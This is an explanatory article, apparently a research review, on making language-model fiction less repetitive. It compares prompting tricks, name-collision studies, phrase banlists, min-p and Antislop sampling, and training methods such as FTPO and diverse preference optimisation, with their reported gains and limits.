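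In the *GENIE* tests, Verbalized Sampling raised the novelty scores of stories by 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the feature. But the scores are hard to interpret because its stories averaged 98 words, while the comparison stories averaged about 500. The five models tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might have done better.

A user can avoid the length problem by asking for five premises of a sentence or two each, picking one at random, and requesting the full story in a new conversation. This method separates choosing the idea from writing the story, but none of these tests included it.

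Showing the model its first story and asking for a different one raised the *GENIE* scores by only 0.01 to 0.03. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise conclude that negative prompting and higher temperatures do little to make plots less alike.

### Drawing story elements outside the model

As with random numbers, a program or a pair of dice can make the choice, and the prompt can state the result. A writer could list 20 settings, 20 occupations and 20 kinds of ending, then draw one of each for every story, which gives 8,000 possible combinations. The draw varies only what is on the lists, so two stories with different settings can still end with the same lesson.

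*GENIE* gives a rough estimate of how much imposing a change on a story can increase its novelty. One model proposed a new value for a single feature of the story, such as its setting, and another rewrote the story to match. Novelty rose from 0.61 to 0.75 for setting and from 0.37 to 0.80 for perspective, but only from 0.67 to 0.72 for plot.

Some of the results were strained, including a story told in the collective voice of canned goods. A model trained on readers' preferences scored the changed stories lower than the originals. It also gave lower scores to stories that had only been paraphrased, so part of the drop came from the rewriting rather than the new elements. Still, writers should leave out any option they wouldn't want to read about.

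Changing the language in which a model reasons can also make its output more varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing several thinking languages gave a wider range of answers than repeated sampling alone could.

### Eight ways to name a character

Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared several of these methods on character names. They collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German, with about 200 stories for each combination of model and strategy. The stories contain 88,919 characters, of whom 57,878 have proper names.

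The table shows how each strategy changed the collision probability, in percentage points averaged over all 20 models. The last two columns give the share of characters whose first name appears in an official register for that language.

| Strategy | Change in collision probability | Real names, English | Real names, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 52% | 43% |
| Instruction to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 46% | 42% |
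| Ban on the model's 20 commonest names | −5.1 | 20% | 9% |
| Placeholders, with names added in a second pass | −4.3 | 39% | 37% |
| Reviewer that sends back overused names | −6.0 | 38% | 21% |
| Drafted name sets, no penalty | −6.2 | 43% | 39% |
| Drafted name sets, moderate penalty | −6.5 | 44% | 37% |
| Drafted name sets, strict cut-off | −6.7 | 44% | 42% |

The vague instruction was the only one that didn't help, and its small increase could be due to chance. With the strict cut-off, the collision probability fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Both figures exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names its characters.

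### Why banned names come back as other names

Banning a model's favourite names does not make its choices among the remaining names more even. Suppose a model names half its characters Elara and a quarter Hemlock, and spreads the rest over 25 names at 1% each. The collision probability, the chance that two independently named characters share a name, is 32%. If a ban on Elara leaves the other names in their old proportions, Hemlock rises to 50%, and the collision probability falls only to 26%.

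Similarly, in the study, Gemma 3 27B used "Hemlock" 44 times in about 200 stories under the ban, and a version of Gemma already trained to avoid overused phrases used "Fitzwilliam" 51 times. Llama 3.3 70B did worse with the ban than without it. It named far more characters and called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, which raised its collision probability from 2.8% to 8.1%.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect. After the ban, collisions on previously common names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while collisions on other names rose from about 0.2% to 1.4%. The total still fell by more than three quarters, so their statement that banlists "do not remove slop" is too strong. The ban did more visible damage to the names themselves, since models that could not use familiar names often invented new ones.

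A single list also doesn't transfer well between languages. The 50 most common names in two languages had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.09.

### Drafting names and penalising used ones

The strategy with the best results, speculative naming, replaces the fixed list with a running count:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names for the characters, each with a probability, as in Verbalized Sampling.
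3. A program scores every name by its share of the characters in the model's ordinary stories or in the current run, whichever is larger. It adds up the scores in each set. The count for the current run takes effect only after 50 names.
4. The program draws a set, giving less weight to sets with high scores.
5. It puts the names into the story and updates the count.

The chance of drawing set *i* is

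$$P(i) = \frac{\hat p_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\, e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

where *p̂* is the probability the model stated, *s* is the set's total score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the invented example below, a story has two characters, the model has proposed only three sets, and λ is 10, the study's moderate setting.

| Names | Stated probability | Scores | Total score | Weight | Chance of selection |
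|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara, Elias | 0.60 | 0.18 + 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.60 × *e*^(−2.3) = 0.060 | 15% |
| Ruth, Tomasz | 0.30 | 0.01 + 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 × *e*^(−0.1) = 0.271 | 68% |
| Odile, Kaelen | 0.10 | 0.00 + 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 × *e*^(−0.4) = 0.067 | 17% |

Without a penalty, Elara and Elias would be drawn 60% of the time. The strict version considers only sets in which every name scores below 0.02 and picks the one with the highest stated probability, here Ruth and Tomasz, instead of drawing at random. If no set qualifies, it picks the set with the lowest total score.

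Drafting sets of options and drawing from them by their stated probabilities produced most of the improvement, cutting the collision probability by 89%, to 0.8%, before any penalty was applied. Someone with only a chat window can do this by hand, using dice for the draw. The penalty matters more over a long run of stories, because a model with no memory of earlier stories keeps returning to the same name. Without the penalty, Elara remained the top name throughout 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9–12% of characters.

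The 0.4% figure somewhat overstates the strict method's success because it counts "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names, although a reader would notice the repeated first name. On first names alone, the two methods were nearly tied, with a collision probability of 1.00% for the strict method and 1.08% for the reviewer. The reviewer needs no earlier sample of the model's names, but its token use is hard to predict, ranging from 470 to 16,885 tokens per story. Speculative naming consistently uses 3.3 times as many tokens as a plain request, and the ban uses 1.3 times as many.

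Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. When they had a preference, they found the strict method's names more natural than the plain ones in six of eight comparisons, and the plain stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the test was too small to show that the method leaves quality unchanged. Better names also don't make the plots any more varied.

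### Style instructions and forbidden phrases

A list of forbidden phrases can fail in the same way as a list of names. If a prompt forbids "a shimmer of light", the model may still reach a point where a similar phrase is likely and write "a glimmer of light" instead. Mozo Quesada and colleagues predict this substitution but leave testing it to future work.

General instructions against clichés mostly left the first four words of sentences as repetitive as before. In one group of stories, the share of the most common opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8%. Vague instructions can therefore fail in prose too. These results don't establish whether a specific ban moves the repetition elsewhere. Testing that would require another search for overused phrases in the new texts.

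Forbidding a word also puts it in the prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which a model used a word despite an instruction not to. In about 27% of these failures, the instruction had made the word more likely, and in 40% it had made the word less likely, but not by enough. Because these percentages cover only failures, they don't show how often a ban backfires overall.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests banning a category rather than a single word, with "do not mention any cities" replacing "do not say Paris". That may work for cities, which are easy to recognise. But for names, telling the model to avoid clichés had no effect, while listing the names to avoid helped a good deal.

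How well an instruction works also depends on what it targets. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, the companion followed bans on particular words more reliably than rules about punctuation and structure. Its prompt forbade ellipses, but 13.0% of its replies still contained one. This result comes from a single open model, and the ban may still have reduced the number of ellipses. GPT-4.1 likewise kept using em dashes when asked for plain prose, but a one-line instruction curbed Claude's use of "not X but Y". A short instruction about one habit is therefore worth trying, as long as someone counts how often the habit appears before and after.

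Choosing among drafts is a way to avoid a repeated phrase without naming it. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that a model asked to rewrite many sentences kept reusing one stock opening. In response, its method now requests six rewrites at a time and assigns each a different framing. A program discards any that fail basic checks, then keeps the one whose opening words it has kept least often so far. This applies the running count from speculative naming to phrases. The paper doesn't report how much the method reduced the repetition.

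### Revising in a second pass

A second pass works best when it targets a specific problem. Adding names in a separate step, with no record of earlier names, still left Elara as the most common name in 8 of 19 models. A reviewer that checked each name against a database did clearly better. A rewrite aimed at "not X but Y" constructions also worked, though it may have overcorrected.

Revision is a poor way to change a plot, as Gemini's edits of its own stories showed. A writer who wants a different ending is better off choosing it before drafting and using revision only for wording.

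### Checking that the writing did not get worse

A higher diversity score may only mean worse text. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B. The DDPO version had the highest embedding distance between its stories, at 0.236, but only 1.7% of the stories were complete. Human raters gave it 1.8 out of 5 for quality and 2.95 for variety. Another version, with a slightly lower distance of 0.226, scored 4.0 and 3.9. Readers may find it hard to see variety in bad stories, or embedding distance may measure something they don't care about.

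The same check works for a change of prompt:

1. Generate equal numbers of texts with the old and new prompts, at similar lengths.
2. Show readers one text from each prompt, in random order and without labels, and ask which is better.
3. Set a minimum standard, remove the texts that fail it, and report how many each prompt lost.
4. Measure variety among the texts that remain, using equal numbers from each prompt.

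A language model can do the first round of scoring, but people should check a sample. *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) used a model trained to judge writing quality, then had three professional writers compare 30 random pairs of outputs. Both evaluations favoured the new system over a plain prompt to the same underlying model.

A small sample can miss a real loss of quality. If readers split 20 pairs evenly between the old and new prompts, they could still prefer the old one in up to 73% of comparisons in a larger sample.

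## Changing how words are sampled or how the model is trained

A prompt can change what a model writes about, but not its sampling rule or weights. Changing those is mostly an option for developers and people who run open models on their own hardware. Some of the methods below change only how each token is drawn from the model's next-token distribution, while others retrain or edit the model to change the distribution itself.

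### Why a high temperature soon costs coherence

The extra risk of a nonsensical token at a high temperature adds up over a text. If it is 1% per token, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from the mistake.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) measured how accuracy falls as temperature rises, using questions with checkable answers. With plain sampling, Mistral 7B solved 29.6% of school maths problems at a temperature of 0.7, 17.5% at 1 and none at 1.5. The much larger Mistral Large (123 billion parameters) held up better, scoring 31% on multiple-choice science questions at a temperature of 1 and 29% at 1.5, but only 3% at 3. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of its replies at 3 probably weren't usable answers. The usable range is probably somewhat wider for fiction, because an odd word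 does less harm to a story than to a calculation.

### Min-p

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p sampling to make high temperatures usable. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's probability:

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

The recommended fraction is 0.05 to 0.1. The threshold rises with the probability of the most likely word, so few alternatives remain when one word is nearly certain, and most remain when many words are about equally likely.

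One of their examples is a sentence that explains a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The table gives the percentage probability of the next word.

| Sampling | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Temperature 3 | 34.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 54.1 |
| Temperature 3 with top-p | 38.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 49.0 |
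| Temperature 3 with min-p | 80.9 | 19.1 | – | – |

With a fraction of 0.1, the threshold is 3.44%, and "water" falls just below it. Top-p does much worse here because the high temperature has moved so much probability into the tail that the rule has to keep many of the unlikely words there.

Min-p clearly limits the damage from a high temperature. With it, Mistral 7B still solved 18.4% of the maths problems at a temperature of 1.5. The evidence that min-p gives better or more varied writing than sampling at an ordinary temperature is weak. Nguyen and colleagues had 54 people rate sets of three stories by Llama 3 70B on a scale of 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, min-p scored 8.02 for quality and 7.74 for diversity, while plain sampling scored 7.96 and 7.66. At a temperature of 3, min-p scored 7.57 for quality and 7.66 for diversity, so the higher temperature had not made the stories seem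 more varied.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed these ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. The original analysis had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. The reanalysis compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on both measures at three temperatures. After a correction for the number of tests, min-p had a significant lead in only one of the 12 comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second round of ratings, in which min-p had an advantage mainly at settings where every method scored worse than at other settings. In practice, min-p is a sensible safeguard for someone who wants a high temperature, but a moderate temperature without it works about as well.

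### What a cut-off can't restore

Min-p, top-p and top-k can only remove tokens, so they are little help once a distribution is narrow. In the earlier test of random digits, post-training left OLMo 3 with 69% of its probability on "3", and a temperature of 2 lowered this to 40%. Adding min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would rule out half of the digits (0, 1, 6, 8 and 9) and raise "3" to 46%.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, give two reasons why such rules fail. One is the shape of the distribution, in which a few good tokens get nearly all the probability and the other good ones lie in a long tail. The other is the order of that tail, where bad tokens often rank above good ones. To test the order, they took single steps in open-ended answers, tried many possible next tokens, let the model finish the text from each one, and had another model judge whether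 the result made sense. For a story by Qwen3.5-35B, good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the ranking, so any cut-off by rank must exclude some good tokens or let in some bad ones.

They also tried an ideal filter, applied only to the first two tokens of each answer, that allowed only tokens judged good. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.40 with this filter, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, each at its best setting that kept at least 80% of answers valid. The results varied a lot around these averages, and the filter can't be used in practice because every candidate token has to be judged. But the comparison suggests that the model's distribution contains usable alternatives that the standard rules miss.

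Sometimes a model ranks the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but the sampler cuts off the list in the wrong place. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, a sampling rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were, got the highest possible score for both validity and variety. Top-k, top-p and min-p did not, because the number of valid tokens changes from step to step. After "New", for example, only four states are possible.

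These losses multiply over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which each token's probability is a constant fraction of the one ranked above it. If nearly every text has to be valid, changing the temperature leaves at most about half of the possible variety at each point where several words would do. After ten such points, at most about a thousandth would remain. Real distributions are less regular, so these figures are only illustrative. Larger models ranked good tokens only slightly better than smaller models did, and even GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

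### Antislop: backing up when a phrase appears

A specific rule can at least remove particular phrases, even if a general one can't restore variety. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds a model's overused phrases, blocks them during sampling and can then train the model to avoid them.

It starts by having the model write 2,000 stories. A program then computes the overuse ratio of each word and each two- or three-word phrase by comparing the stories with general word frequencies, Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books. For Gemma 3 12B, the ratio was 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (the program drops small words such as "against") and 85,513 for "Elara". The second ratio is so high mostly because the name is rare in human text, so its exact size means little. The most overused items form the ban list. A list of 2,000 contains 1,000 words, 500 two-word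 phrases and 500 three-word phrases.

Blocking a phrase is harder than it sounds, because the sampler sees tokens, not phrases. Suppose "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". A ban on the first token would also block "cat" and every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes as usual, and the sampler checks the text for banned phrases.
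2. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10 to the power −10*s*, where *s* is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It draws again, using min-p to exclude incoherent alternatives.
5. If it draws the same token anyway, it lets the phrase stand.

The last two steps allow a banned word where nothing else fits. In an example from the paper, a user asks for an essay on weaving tapestries. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next most likely word, "Mural", has 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the penalty lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is a twentieth as likely as that, so min-p excludes it and the essay can mention tapestries. If a story could instead describe a valley as "a tapestry of fields" or "a patchwork of fields", with probabilities of 0.4 for "tapestry" and 0.3 for "patchwork", the same penalty lowers "tapestry"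 to 0.004. "Patchwork" is then so much more likely that min-p removes "tapestry".

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase from Gemma's stories, and the writing score from a GPT-5 judge rose slightly. Banning the first token of each phrase instead lowered the score from 68 to 28 out of 100 when the list had 8,000 phrases. The sampler can also block sentence patterns, and it eliminated "not X, but Y" from Qwen3 4B's output. People use that pattern too, so a weaker setting would usually be better.

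Banning phrases slows the system down. It produced 69% less text per second with 1,000 banned phrases and 96% less with 8,000, at which point the same text took 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few users need such long lists.

Two other samplers deal with different kinds of repetition. DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") blocks sequences that have already occurred in the same text, so it stops loops but can't detect a phrase that recurs across separate stories. XTC ("Exclude Top Choices") removes the most likely tokens when their probability is above a threshold. This makes the wording less predictable, but Paech and colleagues point out that the most likely token is not always overused.

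### Antislop: training on a single token

To avoid the slowdown, Paech and colleagues train the model to stop using the banned phrases. Each time the sampler backs up, it records the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. For example, after "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara" and the alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

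Their method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), adjusts the scores that the network computes before the softmax. For each alternative, let Δ be its score minus the score of the rejected token. The training penalty is

$$w \ln\left(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta}\right), \qquad w = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{m-\Delta}{m}\right)\right)$$

where *m* is the lead that the alternative should have. The weight *w* shrinks as the lead grows and reaches zero at *m*, so training stops pushing once an alternative is far enough ahead. The default lead is 2, which makes the alternative *e*² or about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two further penalties keep the other scores in place. One lets the scores of the listed tokens move a little before it takes effect, and the other holds the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores.

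When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off the stopping rule, one of these limits, Gemma's writing score fell from 68 to 20 and its output broke down into single repeated words.

| Model and training | Banned phrases | Reduction in their use | Writing score, before and after | Long-story score, before and after | Word variety (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 67.8, 68.9 | 51.3, 47.5 | 101 |
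| Gemma 3 12B, FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.8, 67.5 | 51.3, 52.3 | 95 |
| Gemma 3 12B, DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 67.8, 63.0 | 51.3, 36.6 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 12B, DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 67.8, 54.6 | 51.3, 26.9 | 74 |
| Mistral Small, FTPO | 1,000 | 89% | 72.9, 74.6 | 56.0, 58.4 | 102 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, FTPO | 1,000 | 66% | 64.3, 63.2 | 36.8, 35.6 | 100 |

FTPO did better than DPO on the same examples, though how much better depends on the settings. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, DPO lost less than 1% in quality and still cut the use of 1,000 listed phrases by about 75%. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker result because the researchers changed only its last layer, which they did because the model was prone to repetition during training.

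Language models gave all the quality scores. Most of the writing score covers grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency and repetition, so a stable score shows that training did not break the model, but not that readers liked its prose better. The reduction also counts only phrases on the list. Models told to avoid certain names tend to switch to other names, and the retrained model could likewise have replaced the listed phrases with others. There is some evidence against this happening on a large scale, because the retrained Gemma's new list of overused words and phrases was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's was. Nobody checked whether its plots had become more varied, and nothing in the method should make them so.

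### Rewarding good answers that are also rare

Preference training normally contrasts the best answer in a set with the worst. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only how the pairs are chosen:

1. The model writes many answers to one request, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold sets aside the answers near the top and those near the bottom.
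3. The preferred answer is the rarest of the good ones.
4. The rejected answer is the most common of the poor ones.

Suppose that a model writes lighthouse stories most often, and that four of its stories score 9.5 (a lighthouse), 8 (a bicycle shop), 2 (another lighthouse) and 0 (gibberish). Ordinary DPO would train the model to prefer the lighthouse story that scored 9.5 to the gibberish. With a threshold of 30% of the score range, the new method would train it to prefer the bicycle shop story to the lighthouse story that scored 2. Rarity can be measured by how improbable a story is under the model, how uncommon its words are, or how another model rates it.

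In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B generated 10,000 fictional people, each with a first name, a city and a job. More than 10% were called Astrid. The ratio of different first names to valid answers was 30% before training, 12% after one form of DPO and 52% after the matching form of the new method. Averaged over names, cities and jobs, variety was 8.5% with DPO and 54.1% with the new method. The paper reports this as "45.6% more diverse", but the difference is 45.6 percentage points, a more than sixfold increase.

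The gain on stories was much smaller. The paper's other main figure, a 74.6% increase over DPO, comes from lists of five keywords for a story title. When the untrained Llama turned such lists into one-paragraph stories, sets of 16 stories contained 814 different words on average, 15% more than with the DPO model's keywords (708) and 6% more than with the original model's (766). Their average reward score was slightly lower than with either of the other models' keywords. Different words don't guarantee different plots, and no model in this test learned to write whole stories in a more varied way.

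### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

Sinha and colleagues cancel the advantage that common answers have in ordinary reinforcement learning by dividing each answer's reward by the fraction of answers sampled for the same request that give the same solution. If 12 of 16 answers give one correct solution and 4 give another, each copy of the first gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each copy of the second gets 1/0.25 = 4. The total reward for each solution is therefore 16.

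In theory, training without a KL penalty then ends with probabilities proportional to the rewards. A river metaphor with a reward of 1 and a weaver metaphor with a reward of 0.9 would end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%, whereas the usual optimum can make the river metaphor nearly certain.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 4B using puzzles with several valid solutions, and measured what share of those solutions the model found.

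| Puzzle | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With scaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions | 10% | 61% |

The gains are large but depend on the settings. On the diagrams, other group sizes and limits on the scaling gave results between 18% and 42%.

This method would be difficult to apply to fiction. It has to count identical answers, and two stories are almost never identical, so a developer would first need a reliable way to group stories by idea. Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward also works better for puzzles, where a wrong answer gets no reward. A reward model would probably give a weak story some reward. If 100 weak metaphors each got a reward of 0.1, together they would take 84% of the probability from the river and weaver metaphors. Sinha and colleagues did not test creative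 writing.

### Training towards a target level of variety

A model's answers can be too varied as well as too repetitive. A model that invented a new first name for every character would be less realistic than one that sometimes reused "James". A September 2026 study, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compares a model's variety with that of the people it should resemble. It divides the model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers are the same, by theirs. A ratio of 1 is a match, 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the people do, and anything below 1 means its answers are too varied.

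The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Smaller sets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to it, but a small set of examples from one survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

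A second experiment used programs that people had written to solve coding problems. Two of the four models started out too uniform and the others too varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level of variety.

The study also proves that the difference between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01 and two people give the same answer 30% of the time, two of the model's answers must match between 20% and 40% of the time. The limit holds for any target distribution, including the narrow output of another model. For fiction, a developer would need a large collection of human stories that reflects the intended range, and plots are much harder to learn than survey answers.

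### Editing the weights directly

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) change a model's weights without training it. They run the model on a few creative instructions, such as "Surprise me", and a few plain ones, such as "Be precise". They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives. They then select the weights that score near the top for the creative instructions but not for the plain ones, and increase them by a fixed proportion.

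The method worked best on single words. In a test where models list ten unrelated words, it cut the share of the six models' output made up by the ten most common words from 25.5% to about 15%. The effect was much weaker on longer answers. The average similarity between answers from the same model fell by 2.4% for sentence-length uses of everyday objects and by 5.5% for paragraph-length game-show challenges.

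In a study with 720 participants, some of whom rated a rival method, people rated the edited models' answers about 0.4 standard deviations more original on both tasks, but found the suggested uses for objects less useful. The models' accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell by 3.1 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to protect the weights that mattered for that test, accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points.

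### Comparing the methods

The gains in this table are not on a common scale, because each study measured something different.

| Method | Access needed | Measure | Gain | Effect on quality | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p | Token probabilities | Ratings of story diversity | No clear gain over plain sampling | Less damage at high temperatures | 1B to 123B (stories: 70B) |
| Antislop sampler | Token probabilities, restarting mid-text | Use of listed phrases | Down by up to 100% | Slightly higher score, but much slower | Mainly 12B |
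| FTPO | Weights | Use of listed phrases | Down 66–92% | Writing score within about 2% | 12B to 70B |
| Diverse preference optimisation | Weights, reward model | Different words in short stories | Up 6% on the original, 15% on DPO | Reward slightly lower | 8B |
| Inverse probability scaling | Weights, countable answers | Valid puzzle solutions found | From 10–32% to 44–90% | Not tested on prose | 4B |
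| Fine-tuning towards a target | Weights, human answers | Collision ratio on surveys | Within 10% of the human level | Not tested on prose | 2B to 4B |
| CreativityNeuro | Weights | Similarity of longer answers | Down 2.4–5.5% | Less useful, less accurate | 3B to 14B |

None of these studies showed that its remedy works on a current large model. The largest models in the table, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, date from 2024, and the last four methods have results only for small open models. The remedies might work differently on a larger model with a narrower distribution, as the trouble with training Llama 3.3 70B suggests.

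Developers of large models can evidently remove some habits, since em dashes almost disappeared between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But the published counts don't show how Anthropic did it, and OpenAI gave no figures for models trained after it removed the goblin reward. Among the methods with published details, blocking listed phrases has the clearest results. None of these studies measured whether plots became more varied.
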